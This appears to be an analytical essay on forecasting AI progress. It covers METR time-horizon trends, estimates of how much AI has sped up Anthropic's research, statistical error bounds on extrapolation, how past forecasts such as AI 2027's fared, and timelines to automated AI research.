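Cotra takes σ to be about 1 and works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Effective compute depends on both compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency must grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to supply the whole increase. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Since output rises with the square root of labour, the labour input must rise by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times.

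This would be enough only at the start. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the necessary speedup would reach about 10 times after several months. That speedup means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is much more valuable than having a team of ten, because people in a team have to coordinate.

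The answer is very sensitive to the starting figure. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, the first two steps give:

| Overall pace, relative to the old one | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The first and last rows are the ends of METR's range. The 1.7 row is the part of the speedup that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes to AI, based on METR's figures. Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to the calculated 10. The match is encouraging, but the range is so wide that many other answers from staff would also have seemed to agree. Earlier self-reports were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical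 workers and about 4 times at Anthropic when it released Claude Mythos Preview.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling software progress then takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays on its old path, but only 3 times the labour if compute also triples. On this reasoning, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, not the 80% that METR tentatively estimated. METR is confident that *training* compute was not the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about compute for experiments. That argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so figures for the company's experimental compute would be a better test.

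Better models speed up research, which produces better models. If this loop is strong enough, AI's help could bend the lines upward by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though this figure has been rising. At 15 index points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold annual rise in research productivity, and 15% to an 8-fold rise. If companies stopped adding compute and staff, progress would eventually slow below the 15% threshold, while above it progress would speed up until it ran into a bottleneck such as data or the time that experiments take.

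## Forecasting from the lines

A forecaster who extends the time-horizon line has to choose a starting level, a slope and a target. If growth is exponential, the wait is

T = d · log₂(target/start)

where d is the doubling time. Suppose the best horizon is 40 hours, about a work week, and the question is when it will reach 2,000 hours, about a work year. The target is 50 times the start, or 5.6 doublings. They take about 40 months at seven months each, and about 20 months at TH2's pace of 3.6 months. Counting from METR's update of 20 November 2026, the dates are March 2030 and the end of July 2028.

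An error in the starting level matters less. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the forecast date by eight months on the slower line and four on the faster one, however distant the target is.

### How fast the error grows

Many other technologies have followed straight lines on a logarithmic scale, some for much longer than AI, and their records show how far forecasts from such lines tend to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

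Someone who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead will make errors from two sources. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from the estimated slope, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that slope by τ, so its variance is multiplied by τ². The error therefore grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks as the record gets longer, but even an endless record wouldn't remove the error from future shocks.

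METR's record is about 7.5 years long if a single trend covers all of it, and about 2.5 years long if a new trend began in mid-2024. The table gives the typical error in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | Slope known exactly | 7.5-year record | 2.5-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

If K were one doubling a year, a four-year forecast from the short record would typically be off by a factor of nine.

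The long record is safer only if the drift never changed. TH1.1's line since 2019 rises by 1.9 doublings a year, and its line since 2023 by 2.8. Over four years, the two lines diverge by 3.7 doublings, while the longer record reduces the typical error by only 0.7K. So unless the shocks are very large, a forecaster who believes the drift changed should use the short record and accept a wide interval.

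It is hard to say how wide the forecast range should be, because K is also an estimate. Accounting for the uncertainty in K multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated noise, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes observed. The factor is 2 for five yearly changes and has no finite value for three or fewer, so two and a half years of data is too little to estimate how noisy yearly changes are. Quarterly changes would provide ten data points, but METR's horizon estimates are so imprecise that much of each change would be measurement error.

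Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from earlier points in each record and checking them against what followed. After rescaling, the errors followed the same distribution for many technologies and forecast lengths. That is a good reason to apply the formula to a new technology, provided it progresses like the ones they tested. A technology whose trend has broken once in less than eight years may have another break, and the formula doesn't account for that.

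A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which measures effort by cumulative production and has cost fall as a power of it. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### The lines since Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model on METR's plot when it first came out, had a TH1.1 horizon of 60 minutes. About 21 months later, METR's update put GPT-6 Astra at roughly a work week, according to Faisal. Extending each line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the date of the update gives these horizons:

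| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | METR's main trend in March 2025 | 8 hours | 5 times too low |
| 131 days | TH1.1, since 2023 | 29 hours | 1.4 times too low |
| 104 days | TH1, models from 2024 | 68 hours | 1.7 times too high |
| 89 days | TH1.1, since 2024 | 140 hours | 3.5 times too high |

The horizon doubled 5.3 times over the 21 months, a doubling time of at most 119 days. The 131-day line comes closest to this. But METR (2026) fitted both TH1.1 lines in January 2026, when 11 of the 21 months had already passed, so only the 212-day and 104-day lines were forecasts for the whole period.

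METR's main line forecast much too short a task length. Even the fastest doubling time in its 95% interval, 171 days, gives only 13 hours, because the interval accounted for chance in the choice of tasks and runs but not for a change in the growth rate. METR had reasonably put less trust in the line fitted to models from 2024 on, because so few models supported it, but that line came much closer.

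The change of task suite could explain some of the gap. But for the 212-day line to be right, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would have to be a fifth as long on the old tasks as on the new ones. None of the seven models compared earlier on TH1 and TH1.1 had a horizon that changed by more than a factor of 2.4.

### Forecasts on record

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model's horizon was already at that 80th percentile in November.

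Cotra had abandoned the forecast long before then. In February, METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, Cotra wrote that it no longer seemed likely that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that their horizon would be over 100 hours.

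The new guess follows from the new starting point. At 3.6 months per doubling, the task length doubles three times between early February and the end of December, from 12 hours to 96. Starting instead from 7 hours 38 minutes, Barry's estimate after correcting for noise, three doublings give only 61 hours.

If growth continues at TH2's pace, the time horizon will be about 52 hours at the end of the year. Cotra's January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and the March guess too high by a factor of at least 1.9. The March revision relied heavily on one very imprecise measurement.

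Ryan Greenblatt also made some forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. An eight-hour horizon by August 2025, which Greenblatt had thought plausible, was much too high. Greenblatt then predicted in the Redwood Research post that the horizon would double every 170 days, which was too slow. The post's author also forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, but METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.7.

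Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who took what they predicted for the next six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

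| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

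Todd gives two reasons for these misses. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd read low scores too literally. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a rise from 2% to 4% represents 0.71 units of ability, which is close to the 0.81 for a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% represents only 0.20. So someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year is forecasting a sharp slowdown.

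The misses are not fully independent, because most of the questions concern mathematics, code or the revenue they bring in, and all of those depend on whether the faster trend lasted. A forecaster who wrongly expected it to end would be too low on nearly every question. Todd also notes that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high, and that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

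The biggest miss was on a question with no trend line to extend. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

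### The superexponential curve of *AI 2027*

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* did not extend a straight line. Besides the logistic curve for RE-Bench, they used a time-horizon model in which growth might be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes d, then n doublings take

T = 10d · (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks to zero, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10d. With d at 3.6 months, that is three years.

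The argument for such a curve is that an AI that can do tasks that take a few months may need few new skills to do tasks that take a few years. The blogger titotal devoted much of a long post, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, to arguing that the forecasters had not justified the curve.

Oddly, the starting horizon, which METR measures most carefully, does not appear in 10d. A model that can do one-second tasks and a model that can do one-hour tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date if their next doubling took equally long. The date depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 20d, or in six years instead of three.

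Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked titotal's article for errors and released an updated model before the article came out. titotal said the update helped with some of the objections but most still stood. The forecasters accepted that they had made some mistakes but kept their main conclusions. They argued that publishing a flawed model is useful because other people can criticise it and build on it. That is a reasonable defence of publishing, but it doesn't make the curve more likely to be right.

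In August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the superexponential line on a graph from *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter called this strong evidence against the model. By Todd's account, models reached three hours in April 2026. At the recent pace, they would reach four hours around June.

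Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes in February 2025. The superexponential curve predicted that the horizon would double four times, to four hours, in ten months. It took about 16 months, so progress ran at a little over 60% of the predicted speed. At the 212-day doubling time of METR's straight-line trend, four doublings would have taken 28 months, until June 2027. The superexponential forecast was about six months too early, and the straight-line forecast, which many people considered more sober, was about a year too late.

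A wider comparison gives a similar figure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of each measurable quantity in the scenario with its predicted pace. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which it placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

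The scenario was nearly right about the pace, but none of this shows that growth was superexponential. A faster trend with a constant doubling time of 119 days explains the data equally well and also puts the four-hour mark in June 2026.

### Later models and other starting points

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version set this milestone at a particular 80% time horizon and converted that horizon into the effective compute needed to reach it.

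*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because of TH1.1 and new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the horizon required for the milestone from three years of work to one. On a straight line from that model's 80% horizon of a little over an hour, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement would bring it forward by another six.

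By August, the forecasters were looking for an alternative to the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They also say that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different dates. Their favourite replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

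T = d · log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

U₀ is the uplift now and U₁ is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo estimated U₀ at 2, U₁ at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The gap is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The target now matters much less, since using the full model's figure of 32 instead of 20 would delay the date by less than four months. But the starting value is very uncertain. A METR trial found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, raising the starting value from 1.04 to 4 moves the milestone from 44 months away to 13.

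Researchers can in principle measure today's uplift, whereas nobody can measure the horizon at which a company would dismiss its engineers. But measuring uplift is getting harder. METR said in its progress report for December to February that its trial method is now unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Many also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of uplift.

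Horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. It is weak support, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The differences between people were much larger:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
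| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three forecasters worked together on one model and had the same data, but the trend lines left so much to judgment that their medians spanned 26 months and their 90th percentiles spanned 40 years.

In February 2026, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated. Simplifying the model makes it easier to see which input determines the date, but doesn't make the inputs less uncertain. In Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown, the trend line bends downward from about 2028.

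### If the acceleration compounds

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts more than any new point on the horizon plot. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, better AI should increase it further. Cotra wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. She called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

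In a toy calculation, the forecast depends strongly on how much progress it takes to double the pace. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again each time AI makes what used to be two years of progress. The next doubling takes about nine months, the one after that takes about four, and the pace becomes infinite after about 17 months. If each doubling requires what used to be four years of progress, this would take 35 months. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before, the pace keeps doubling at regular intervals and never becomes infinite.

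So far the pace has doubled about once, and even that is uncertain, so the record can't show which of these cases applies.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts five days after METR's report. Their new milestone was the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now expected it in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

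They compared several ways of extending the recent data:

| What they extended | Expected date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, its skill in choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| The growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
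| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so if the measurements are right, the milestone would be close even without it. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and several of the methods use the same few months of data from one company.

The result from the AI Futures Model deserves the least weight. Even in Kokotajlo's version, a speed-up of that size by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, so keeping only the runs that match selects unusual combinations of inputs. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later. They listed possible reasons for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion, so it is hard to know whether the remaining runs match for the right reasons.

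Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that the others tend to treat as one. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, which Davidson now finds much more likely. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating without extra compute. This depends on a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI.

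Davidson thinks the recent data show that AI capability adds much more labour than expected. They also count against some economists' view that a shortage of compute cancels almost any gain in labour, since progress sped up even though compute growth did not. But compute could still become a bottleneck at a higher level of automation, where Davidson had always thought one more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not compound, and is less bullish than Lifland and colleagues. Even without compounding, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

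### Which horizon counts as the milestone

A straight line can give a date for a 2,000-hour horizon, but it can't show whether an AI with that horizon could replace a research team. The target is a separate judgment, and it can move the date as much as the slope does. These are the waits in months from a horizon of 40 hours:

| Target | Doublings | 7 months each | 3.6 months each | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time |
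|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2.1 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| One work year | 5.6 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Ten work years | 9.0 | 63 | 32 | 22 |
| 125 work years | 12.6 | 88 | 45 | 26 |

For a target of one work year, halving the pace delays the forecast date by about 19 months. Keeping the faster pace but raising the target to 125 work years, a threshold that AI Futures Project has used for automated coding, delays it by 25 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about two doublings. The choice of target matters least on the superexponential curve, where the last seven doublings take only ten months. Someone who expects such a curve can therefore give a fairly definite date without a precise target.

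Some critics doubt that any horizon is a good enough basis for forecasts. Naam argues from company data that AI's horizon on real research work is far shorter than on benchmarks and is growing more slowly. METR's own update gives some support to this view. According to Newsroom America, the central question is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work whose success is harder to measure, such as choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said much more work is needed to understand them.

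If research depends on judgment that improves slowly, the horizon on checkable tasks could pass a work year without AI automating the research. The trend line would be accurate, but a work year would be the wrong threshold for automated research. Testing this requires measuring checkable work separately from work that depends on judgment, as Kinniment and colleagues do.

Cotra gives a reason for setting the target much lower. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and people nearly always split a project of several years into parts. Most long projects may therefore be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one doubling beyond the latest horizon, might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some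 agents managing and others doing the work.

Cotra doubts that this would work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

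Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose a team could finish a 2,000-hour project in two months, or about 330 working hours. On that scale, the project is three doublings beyond a 40-hour task instead of 5.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait falls from 20 months to 11.
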